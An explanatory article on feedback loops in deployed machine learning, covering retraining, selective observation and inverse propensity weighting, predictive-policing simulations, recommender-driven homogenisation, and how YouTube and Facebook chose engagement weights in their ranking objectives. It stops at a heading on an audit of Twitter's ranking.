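# Feedback Loops Among Training Data, Model Objectives, User Behaviour and Advertising in Deployed Machine Learning

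## What a feedback loop in deployed machine learning is

A feedback loop in machine learning occurs when a system's outputs affect its later inputs or training data. Such loops are common in software that ranks, recommends or scores things for people. For example, a video site chooses which videos to show, viewers watch some of them, and the record of what they watched is used to train the next version of the recommendation software. Advertising pays for many of these systems, so their operators have a financial interest in what people do on them and for how long.

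### Training, deployment and retraining

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function's output comes close to the right answer on past examples. Each example pairs features, which are facts available beforehand, with an outcome. For a model that predicts how long a viewer will watch a video, the features might include the viewer's history and the video's length, and the outcome would be the number of minutes watched. The objective is the measurable quantity that training increases or reduces. In this case, it could be the average gap between predicted and actual minutes, which training minimizes.

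A deployed model makes predictions about new cases, and people or software act on them. For example, a bank lends money or a site shows a video. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, divide the machine learning process into measurement, learning, action and feedback. They draw it as a circle because people's responses to the actions change the patterns the model is meant to capture.

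A model's accuracy declines on newer data as the world changes, but fitting a new model costs money (*When to retrain a machine learning model*, 2025). Retraining means fitting the model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use, then deploying the result. Schedules vary considerably. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) treats weekly retraining as normal practice for daily sales data. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), industrial pipelines can take hours or days from end to end, and operators often choose fixed schedules because they are predictable. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system that keeps training on users' reactions while it serves them. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this system with the usual separation of training from serving.

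Many of these systems are ranking systems, which score items for a user and show the highest-scoring ones first. A large site usually narrows its catalogue to a manageable set of candidates before scoring and ordering them.

### One turn of the loop on a video site

A hypothetical but fairly ordinary free video site uses a model to predict how long each viewer would watch each video, shows each viewer the videos with the highest predictions, sells advertisements, and retrains the model every Sunday night.

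On Monday morning, the model in use has been trained on four weeks of viewing logs. A viewer who watched two bread-baking videos last week opens the home page. The model predicts six minutes of viewing for a sourdough lesson, two for a news clip and one and a half for a concert recording. The sourdough lesson goes to the top of the page, and the concert recording does not appear on it. The log then records that the viewer watched the lesson for seven minutes, but it has no data on how long they would have watched the concert, which might have been an hour.

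If the site runs one advertisement for every five minutes of viewing, longer viewing also means more advertisements sold, so the managers have a reason to keep viewing time as the objective. On Sunday the engineers refit the model on logs that now include the seven minutes. Next week's prediction for baking videos is slightly higher for this viewer and for others with similar histories, so the page shows them more baking videos.

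Real services broadly resemble this. *Generative Regression Based Watch Time Prediction for Short-Video Recommendation* (2024) describes a viewing-time model trained on four days of logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users, and tested on the fifth day. Feng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation*, link accurate predictions of viewing time to better rankings and to platform revenue. YouTube's system is more complex than the invented one. YouTube says it uses likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys as well as watch history, and puts the total at over 80 billion signals a day.

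Netflix's new homepage model begins its training on pages that Netflix has already shown and that viewers responded to well. Once the model produces those pages itself, a feedback loop forms, and *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated training on the model's earlier output "risks model degeneration". Netflix engineers add a further stage of training that weighs how strongly viewers responded, so that the model does more than imitate its predecessors.

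A loop can also form with almost no human reaction. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a system that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware and places them accordingly. Every job it places adds a measured speed to a table, and each night a new model trains on the last 30 days of that table, about 750,000 job attempts. LEAP's placements therefore help determine which job and hardware combinations it has measurements for.

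### Open and closed loops

The vocabulary comes from control engineering. Caltech's *Introduction* defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more systems each influence the other. The systems form a closed loop when they are connected in a cycle, and an open loop when the cycle is broken. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for the set hours however warm the room is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature that the heater has helped to produce. Feedback is not in itself a defect, and engineers often prefer closed loops because, as LibreTexts' *Introduction* explains, feedback can make a system less sensitive to outside disturbances. But a thermostat has a target that somebody chose, whereas the video site has no target for how much baking a person should watch, and its model is trained on a log that its own page helped to fill.

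Retraining a model doesn't by itself create a closed feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as open-loop with memory if new examples are added to its training data regardless of its decisions. A weather model refitted every day on new readings is close to this case, because its forecasts don't affect the weather. A model that is never retrained can still be part of a closed loop. For example, this week's recommendations affect what users watch, and next week the same model takes that viewing history as input.

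Much of the research on recommender systems has tested them as if they were open-loop. The usual test hides part of a fixed log and checks the model's predictions against the hidden part. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without any model updates. For their own review, they screened 347 records and kept 24 studies that tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds of simulation or on live users.

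### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by which part of the system a decision alters. In their scheme, a person from some population has real attributes $\theta$, such as interest in a video or ability to repay a loan. Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly, so the system uses measured features $x$, which the model $f$ turns into a prediction $\hat{y} = f(x)$ of the outcome $y$. A rule then turns the prediction into a decision $d$, for instance "show the video if $\hat{y}$ exceeds 0.5". In each loop, $d$ alters an earlier part of this process.

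| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be scored | A speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, some of them give it up, and its later training data come more and more from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real attributes, $\theta$ | The video site recommends political videos of one leaning, and a viewer's opinions move towards them |
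| Feature | The measured features, $x$ | The site fills a viewer's history with baking videos, and the history feeds the next prediction whether or not the viewer's interest has changed |
| Model | Which examples enter the training or test data | A hiring model receives performance records only for the people whom the firm hired |
| Outcome | The outcome, $y$, before anyone records it | A lender charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher rate, which makes default more likely |

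The outcome loop closes only if somebody uses the recorded outcome again, for example as training data. Otherwise the lender's decision affects the borrower but leaves the lender's model unchanged.

The kind of error a feedback loop can affect depends on which part of the system it changes. Sampling and model loops change who appears in the data, and so how well the data represent the population. Feature and outcome loops change how well a measurement matches what it stands for. Individual loops change the people themselves, so the data may describe them accurately while recording the effects of earlier unfair decisions.

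Several loops can run at once, and they may be indistinguishable in the logs. Suppose the sourdough viewer clicks on more baking videos after a month of seeing them. The viewer may have come to like baking more, which would be an individual loop. Or the history may have filled up with baking because the page offered little else, while the viewer's taste stayed the same. The clicks look the same in both cases. People can also respond on purpose. A loan applicant may open extra credit lines to look safer on paper without becoming better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call such strategic responses adversarial, without implying malice.

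The five-part scheme is a convenient way to sort the cases in the literature. Pagan and colleagues, who proposed it, checked it against 27 papers, most of them about fairness, and note that others could split the categories more finely.

### Loops that reinforce and loops that correct

A self-reinforcing loop amplifies a change. When a video site promotes a video, the video gains views, which raise its predicted viewing time, so the site promotes it further. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a published forecast of a low sale price for a house can similarly put off buyers and bring the price down. A self-correcting loop counteracts a change. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear and enough drivers take it, the road fills up.

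*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two more serious examples, both from hospitals, throughout its review. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The second prediction turns out wrong because it led the hospital to provide care that helped. A model retrained on those records could rate similar patients as low-risk, and if the hospital then withdrew the follow-up care, readmissions would rise again.

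Engineers call reinforcing feedback positive and correcting feedback negative. These terms can be confusing, because the readmission loop is "negative" but welcome. The labels are also not enough to predict how a system will behave over time. A promoted video eventually runs out of people who want to watch it, so its growth levels off despite the reinforcing loop. A correcting loop can also fail to settle, because if each morning's traffic forecast repeats the previous day's conditions, drivers may switch back and forth between two roads from day to day. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether the whole system converges, and whether the state it reaches is desirable.

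Their simulations produced both outcomes. Each had 1,000 users in two groups and a single video, which the system recommended to users whose predicted interest exceeded 0.5. In the run with a sampling loop, group 2 began with less interest in the video. Users who didn't get the recommendation left, and new users resembled those who remained. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In the run with a feature loop, both groups were equally interested, but the system initially underestimated group 2's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks corrected the estimate, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps.

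The model loop fell somewhere in between. Starting from an untrained model, the system quickly became accurate for group 1 but stayed inaccurate for group 2, whose members rarely got the recommendation and so rarely entered the training data. Accuracy for group 2 eventually caught up, but only because random noise occasionally put one of its members above the threshold. These results follow from rules the researchers wrote, so the runs show that a loop can shrink a bias as well as enlarge it, but not how often real loops do either.

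The same feedback loop can have opposite effects on individual users and on users as a whole. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on purchases. Individual customers came to buy a wider range of items, but under most of the recommenders tested, total demand became more concentrated on a few items.

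### Two things that are not feedback

Data can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. When schools close for the summer, children watch more cartoons, and a video site's predictions go wrong until the site retrains its model. Fybish and Susnjak give the ageing of a hospital's patients as another example of outside change. They contrast this with a triage model that shifts its own data by altering when and how patients arrive.

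A change caused by the model and one caused by outside events can look identical on a chart of prediction error. To tell them apart, the site needs a comparison, such as a group of viewers whose pages it fills without the model. If cartoon viewing rises as much in that group as elsewhere, the holidays are the more likely cause. Retraining the model lets it catch up with an outside change. But if the cause is performativity, the power of a deployed prediction to change the outcome it predicts, deploying the retrained model may change the data again.

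A badly chosen proxy is a separate fault. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing somebody wants, as when a police force uses arrests to measure crime or a firm uses sales to measure how good an employee is. Viewing time is a biased proxy for interest. Feng and colleagues note that people tend to spend more minutes on engaging longer videos, so a model can end up favouring long videos at the expense of what viewers care about. Counting finished videos instead favours short ones. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* (2025), by engineers at Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, reports that a system tuned for completion can score well just by delivering more short videos, while total viewing time falls.

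Both faults can occur without a feedback loop. A site that trained its model once, on videos it had shown at random, and never retrained it would still favour long videos if it ranked by viewing time. Fixing the proxy also leaves any loop in place. One remedy that Feng and colleagues describe sorts videos into groups of similar length and predicts viewing time only relative to the rest of the group. A site that adopted it would solve much of the length problem, but on Sunday night it would still retrain on whatever its own page had shown that week.

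## How a system's choices decide what data it collects

The invented video site couldn't learn how long the viewer would have watched the concert recording because it left the recording off the page. Most deployed systems have similar gaps in their logs, and the gaps aren't random because they depend on the system's own predictions. A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about policing systems, which get data on crime only from the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. This selective observation drives the model loop in Pagan and colleagues' scheme.

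The records that do exist also depend on where the site put each item. People click more on items near the top of a list, which is called position bias. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates this bias by giving the item in place $n$ a weight of $n^{-0.8}$, which is 1 for the top place, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. The simulated users multiply this weight by the enjoyment they expect and pick the item with the highest product, so the tenth item beats the first only if a user expects to enjoy it more than six times as much. A site that retrains on clicks without allowing for position will treat the top item's clicks as a sign of quality and will probably put it at the top again.

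### Dividing by the probability of exposure

Suppose the site has one slot on its page and two videos to put there. On each visit the software picks video A with probability 0.9 and video B with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 visits it shows A 900 times and B 100 times. Viewers click A 90 times and B 12 times.

A received far more clicks than B, but the site also showed it nine times as often. A model trained on the raw counts would favour A even more. To correct for this, the site can divide each click by the probability that it would show that video on that visit. Each click on A then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each click on B counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The totals, 100 for A and 120 for B, estimate the clicks each video would have received if the site had shown it on all 1,000 visits. B's estimated click rate is therefore 12%, compared with 10% for A.

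Here, dividing clicks by showings would have given the same rates. The weights become useful when the probability of being shown a video differs between visitors. If the site shows B mainly to people who like that sort of video, B's plain click rate mostly describes those people. Dividing each click by the probability that the visitor would be shown B gives more weight to the few clicks from everyone else.

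The general method is called inverse propensity scoring. Suppose that on visit $i$ the software chose item $y_i$ for a visitor with features $x_i$, that it did so with probability $q_i$, and that $\delta_i$ is 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 otherwise. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, give each visit a weight $w_i = \pi(y_i \mid x_i)/q_i$, where $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a new selection rule $\pi$ would make the same choice. The estimated click rate of the new rule over $N$ visits is the average of the weighted clicks:

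$$\frac{w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_N\delta_N}{N}.$$

For the rule "always show B", $\pi$ equals 1 on the visits where B appeared and 0 on the others, so the formula gives 12 × 10 / 1,000, or 12%. The site gets this estimate without deploying the rule.

However, the 12% comes from only 100 showings. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88/100}$, or about 3 percentage points, compared with 1 point for A, so B's two-point lead could easily be luck. Dividing by 0.1 removes the disadvantage B had in the raw counts, but it also multiplies every lucky click by ten.

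The same problem appears at a much larger scale in the data that Lefortier and colleagues released from Criteo, a company that places banner advertisements. For over 103 million displays, Criteo's software chose the products in each banner partly at random and recorded the probabilities. For banners with one product, the estimated click rate of the rule in use was 0.536%, with a 99% margin of error of about 0.001 points. For a rule that picked products uniformly at random, the estimate was 0.48% and the margin was about fifty times as wide, because that rule often picks products that Criteo's software rarely showed. Banners with six products allow so many combinations that the largest weight exceeded two quadrillion. The researchers limited their benchmark to one-product banners.

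Reweighting works only if the software records its probabilities as it makes each choice and every option has some chance of appearing. If the site never shows the concert recording, there are no clicks on it to reweight.

### What exploration costs

Exploration means showing some items the model does not rate highest, to learn about them. The 100 showings of B were exploration, and they happened to turn out well. If B's true click rate had been 4%, the site would have lost about six clicks. To bring B's standard error down to one percentage point, the site would need roughly 1,060 showings, which at the same rate would take over 10,000 visits. A real site has to do this for a whole catalogue, with new items arriving all the time.

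The cost of randomising a system's choices depends heavily on the setting. Lefortier and colleagues say that randomising the products inside a banner is affordable, whereas randomising web search results is much more expensive. The cost is higher still for a lender. Approving a few randomly chosen applicants from among those the model rejects would show how many of them repay, but some would default, which would harm those borrowers as well as the lender. A designer can reduce the cost by randomising only among items that score nearly as well as the top one, but the log will then still contain very little about the items the model scores badly, where its errors are hardest to notice.

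### Predictive policing: the Oakland study

The best-known example of a system that gathers data where its own predictions point comes from policing. PredPol, an American company, sold software that forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Its published algorithm borrows from earthquake modelling. The forecast crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)},$$

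where $\mu_r$ is a background rate and each past crime, at time $t_i$, adds some risk that fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The constant $\theta$ sets how strongly one crime raises the forecast for later ones. The sum covers recorded crimes only, so a crime that nobody reports or discovers has no effect on the forecast.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), ran this algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics with a national health survey. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in police records as the areas outside them.

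Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose places for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Its choices would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity came from old records, without any feedback loop. They then simulated a loop by assuming that patrols would increase the crimes observed in a targeted place by 20%, and adding those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The forecasts for targeted places rose further and further above those for other places. Lum and Isaac described the software as predicting where police would go rather than where crime would happen.

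The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study involved no actual predictions from a police deployment. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crimes, precisely because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check on police records. Lum added that reports from the public also vary between neighbourhoods, so leaving out arrests would not make the data representative. This reply is good on bias in the records but weaker on the feedback loop, because a resident's call to the police doesn't depend on earlier patrols in the way a crime discovered by officers does.

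### The urn model and its correction

Ensign and colleagues set out to prove when such a loop runs away. Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area, and the mix of colours represents the current estimate of where crime happens. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. They start by assuming that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both areas, which favours the system, and that nobody else reports any.

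If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of A balls settles to a random value that follows a Beta distribution, whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so the officer could easily end up spending nearly every day in one of two identical areas. If the officer had picked an area at random each day, the records would eventually have shown that the areas were alike.

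Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose a patrol finds a crime with probability 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. When a new ball enters the urn, the probability that it is a B ball is

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the current numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the crime rates. With equal numbers of balls this is 52.4%, as it should be. But once B's share of the urn has reached 52.4%, the officer visits B more often, and the probability for the next ball is 54.8%. B's share rises towards that, which pushes the probability up again. The process settles only when B's share reaches 100%. With figures for the two Oakland areas that had the most recorded drug incidents, the correct share for the first was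 56.7%, and the simulated urn sent every patrol there.

Reports from residents greatly reduce the error, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reports cannot remove the error entirely, but under their formula it can be small. In the case of 10% and 11%, if discovered and reported crimes count equally, B gets 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%. The error is larger when the areas differ more or when the model relies mainly on discovered crime. These results assume that residents report crime at its true rate.

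Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some records. If police go to A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B. When the crime rates are equal, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 of its crimes and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9, so the records from the two areas balance. This is a cruder version of dividing by the probability of exposure, and the researchers connect it to a weighting method that survey statisticians have used since 1952. Because the correction changes only the input data, a police force could apply it without access to the software's internals. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated noisily around the right share.

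### Later evidence on policing

A team that included PredPol's founders ran a randomised field trial in Los Angeles, reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Officers received patrol maps from the algorithm on some days and from human analysts on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests in the areas marked on the maps were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was recorded crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, the kind of data for which the urn model predicts a weaker loop. The trial couldn't show whether arrests under the analysts were already biased. Because the two methods alternated at random from day to day, it was also poorly suited to detecting a bias that builds up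 over months.

Data on reported crime is also incomplete, because victims don't report every crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated a city patterned on survey data from Bogotá, where victims in some districts report crime less often than in others. Predicted hotspots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting. Removing crimes discovered by police from the data would not fix this, because it would not add the unreported crimes.

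Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's algorithm with the older practice of sending officers to recent hotspots. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore using real crime records, and varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and on average it was also fairer on most measures. But the gap between neighbourhoods widened over time in all eight settings with PredPol, and in fewer with the hotspot methods. When the simulation used all types of crime, patrols mostly drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland pattern. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol's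 patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods.

The Baltimore runs suggest that the feedback loop occurs, but less regularly than the urn model implies, because shifts in reported crime sometimes pulled patrols back. But the simulation assumes that recorded crimes are all the crimes that occurred, that the reporting rate is the same everywhere and that police presence has no effect on crime.

Some deployed systems may never have formed much of a feedback loop, because predictions that people ignore cannot affect what data is collected. Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* describes an analysis of more than 23,000 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, of which fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported to police. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), a Plainfield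 captain says of the software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all."

### Do recommendations make people more alike?

A video site or shop that records only reactions to its own suggestions may keep suggesting similar things to similar people, which could narrow what they consume. Chaney and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated users and six ways of recommending, including random choice and an ideal system that had access to each user's true tastes. In one version, the other systems trained once, after 50 steps without recommendations. In the second, they retrained at every step on data from users who had already seen their suggestions.

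To measure how alike people became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared this overlap with the overlap under the ideal system, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items. When systems were trained only once, the excess overlap was small and faded. With repeated training, every system except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess grew without users enjoying their choices correspondingly more. The users who enjoyed their choices least tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

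In a preliminary test in the same simulation, weighting reduced the excess overlap and raised enjoyment, so correcting for exposure seems to help here too. Chaney and colleagues also warn researchers about testing on such logs. The public MovieLens data come from a site that recommends films by comparing users' behaviour, so methods of that type will probably score higher on these data than they should.

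Diversity can increase for each person while decreasing across everyone. Suppose ten customers each buy one book, all different, so the shop's sales cover ten titles. If every customer then buys the same five bestsellers, each has a wider range, but the shop's sales cover only five titles. The online-shop simulation described earlier showed a similar pattern, which researchers call the diversity paradox.

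Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, ran a two-year simulation starting from the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. In the simulation, eight recommenders retrained every month, and the share of choices that users took from the recommender ranged from none to all. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is even across items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it.

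On the Amazon data, total demand generally became more concentrated as users relied more on recommendations. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of total demand was 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions and 0.95 when everybody did. In one example, purchases of coffee were 36% higher when users took 80% of their choices from the recommender than when they took 20%, while purchases of an electrical outlet were 86% lower. Changes were much smaller on the Last.fm data, so the effect seems to depend on the catalogue as well as the recommender.

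Heavier use of recommendations mostly went with more even individual consumption at the end of the two years, strongly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. But within each run individual consumption became less even month by month, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is an illusion. Their results don't fully support this, because the decline also occurred when nobody followed the recommender, so the recommender can't be its only cause. The simulation's rule for unaided choices may be responsible for much of the decline, since 80% of the candidates it offers are already popular or familiar to the user. The individual measure also counts only items that a person has consumed at least once, so someone who listens equally to three artists scores as more diverse than someone who listens to fifty but has a few favourites. The result on total demand is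 better supported, because it comes from comparing runs that differ only in how often users follow the recommender.

Both studies depend on invented rules for how people choose. The users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation have fixed tastes, pick exactly one item at every step and know in advance nearly all of an item's value to them. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, a user's choices depend partly on how popular each item already is. These simulations can show that retraining on a system's own logs is enough to produce convergence under plausible rules, but the size of the effect on a real service could be quite different.

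### People who leave

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users never leave the site, and Barlacchi and colleagues kept only users who were active for at least three months of each year. On a real service, the people it serves worst are likely to leave first, and the service then stops collecting data from them. This process shrank one group in Pagan and colleagues' run with a sampling loop.

A service can also appear to improve when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 800 viewers of the video site rate it 8 out of 10 and 200 concert fans rate it 3, for an average of 7. If 150 of the concert fans leave, the average rises to 7.7, although no one's rating has changed. The next model then trains on data from fewer concert fans and will probably serve the remaining 50 even less well.

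Weighting can help while some of the group remain, but it makes errors larger and works only if the remaining fans resemble those who left. Exploration can help if it reaches people early, for example by showing new arrivals a wider mix of videos before the model has much history on them. Once the whole group has gone, the site has to get data from outside its own logs, perhaps by surveying people who closed their accounts.

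## How the objective decides which behaviour counts

A viewer may click on one post, spend two minutes reading another and leave an angry reply under a third. Even with a complete log of these actions, someone at the company has to choose how much each one counts in deciding what the site shows next. On many platforms, that choice is expressed as a short list of numbers.

### How a ranking score adds up

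The ranking system behind a social feed usually predicts several kinds of engagement for each post. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies, shares and return visits. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

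The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability or amount of action $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight, then

$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_Kp_K.$$

Suppose two posts compete for the top of an invented feed, a friend's photo of a new kitchen and a local dispute about parking.

| Predicted action | Weight | Kitchen photo | Parking dispute |
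|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Minutes of viewing | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share | 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hide | −10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **Score** | | **1.25** | **0.90** |

The photo ranks first when the weight on replies is 5. If the company raises that weight to 20, the photo scores 1.55 and the dispute 2.10, so the dispute ranks first. The order flips at a weight of about 10.8. No prediction has changed, and the viewer is still three times as likely to hide the dispute as the photo. Because of position bias, the dispute will then probably get extra replies, which the next model will train on.

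Training produces the predictions, but people choose how much weight each one gets, and small oversights can matter. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook combined its predictions into one score for each post in each user's feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but the formula had no upper limit and a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it suspected was harmful, but this made no practical difference to a post with a billion points.

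### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put video views above everything else and used machine learning to maximise clicks. According to Business Insider, views surged but users grew frustrated. In YouTube's own account of the system, Goodrow later gave the example of a viewer who wants footage of a Wimbledon match, but clicks on one video after another and finds only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. That search scores higher on clicks than one that finds the footage straight away.

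In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, so its suggestions would favour videos that increased the time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, and total viewing time rose. Both changes would be expected from the new objective, so neither shows that viewers were better off. YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that longer viewing gave its partners more chances to earn revenue.

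By 2021 the company had qualified that view. Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal". YouTube had started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave four or five. Since most people don't fill in a survey for every video, YouTube trained a model to predict the missing ratings. It held back some real answers to check the predictions.

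Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction could favour false videos, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also trains a model on human evaluators' judgements and uses it to promote or demote videos. The resulting objective combines clicks, minutes watched, predicted ratings and evaluators' judgements, and YouTube says that the importance of each signal varies by viewer.

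### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook changed its objective in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, announced that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. He warned publishers that they might lose viewers and traffic. Internally, the company called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its details became public in 2021 through documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

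On the points scale in the documents, a like was worth 1, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Press accounts disagree about the value of accepting an event invitation. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) puts it at 15 points, while *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) puts it at 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for closeness, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, whether it was kind or abusive.

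Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The answers suggested that people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. The staff also drew on experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights were thus based on estimates of both what people valued and what would keep them contributing. Jenna Burrell, a researcher whom Metz interviewed, pointed out that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

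The change had some success by Facebook's own measures. It slowed a fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Time spent on the site fell according to Hagey and Horwitz but rose according to a 2019 note that Metz cites. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was spreading misinformation and abuse. One Polish party estimated that it had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative in response to the change. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media.

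Facebook revised the formula several times:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A reaction emoji falls from five likes to four |
| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, Facebook reduces a boost based on predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares |
| 2020 | All reactions fall to 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | The angry reaction falls to zero, while "love" and "sad" rise to two likes |
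| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts |

In an April 2020 memo, a Facebook employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing a wider version of the change to reshares but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had begun as a proxy for good social contact, but by then it was a reason to reject changes that staff thought would make the feed healthier.

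The angry reaction got most of the publicity, perhaps more than it deserved. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions and that the Washington Post's headline singled out anger. Angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. However, a feed ranks individual posts, and Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and "toxic" political posts. According to the documents that Merrill and Oremus reviewed, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence after the weight went to zero, and their activity on the site didn't fall. The weight seems to have made feeds worse without increasing use of the site.

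### An audit of Twitter's ranking

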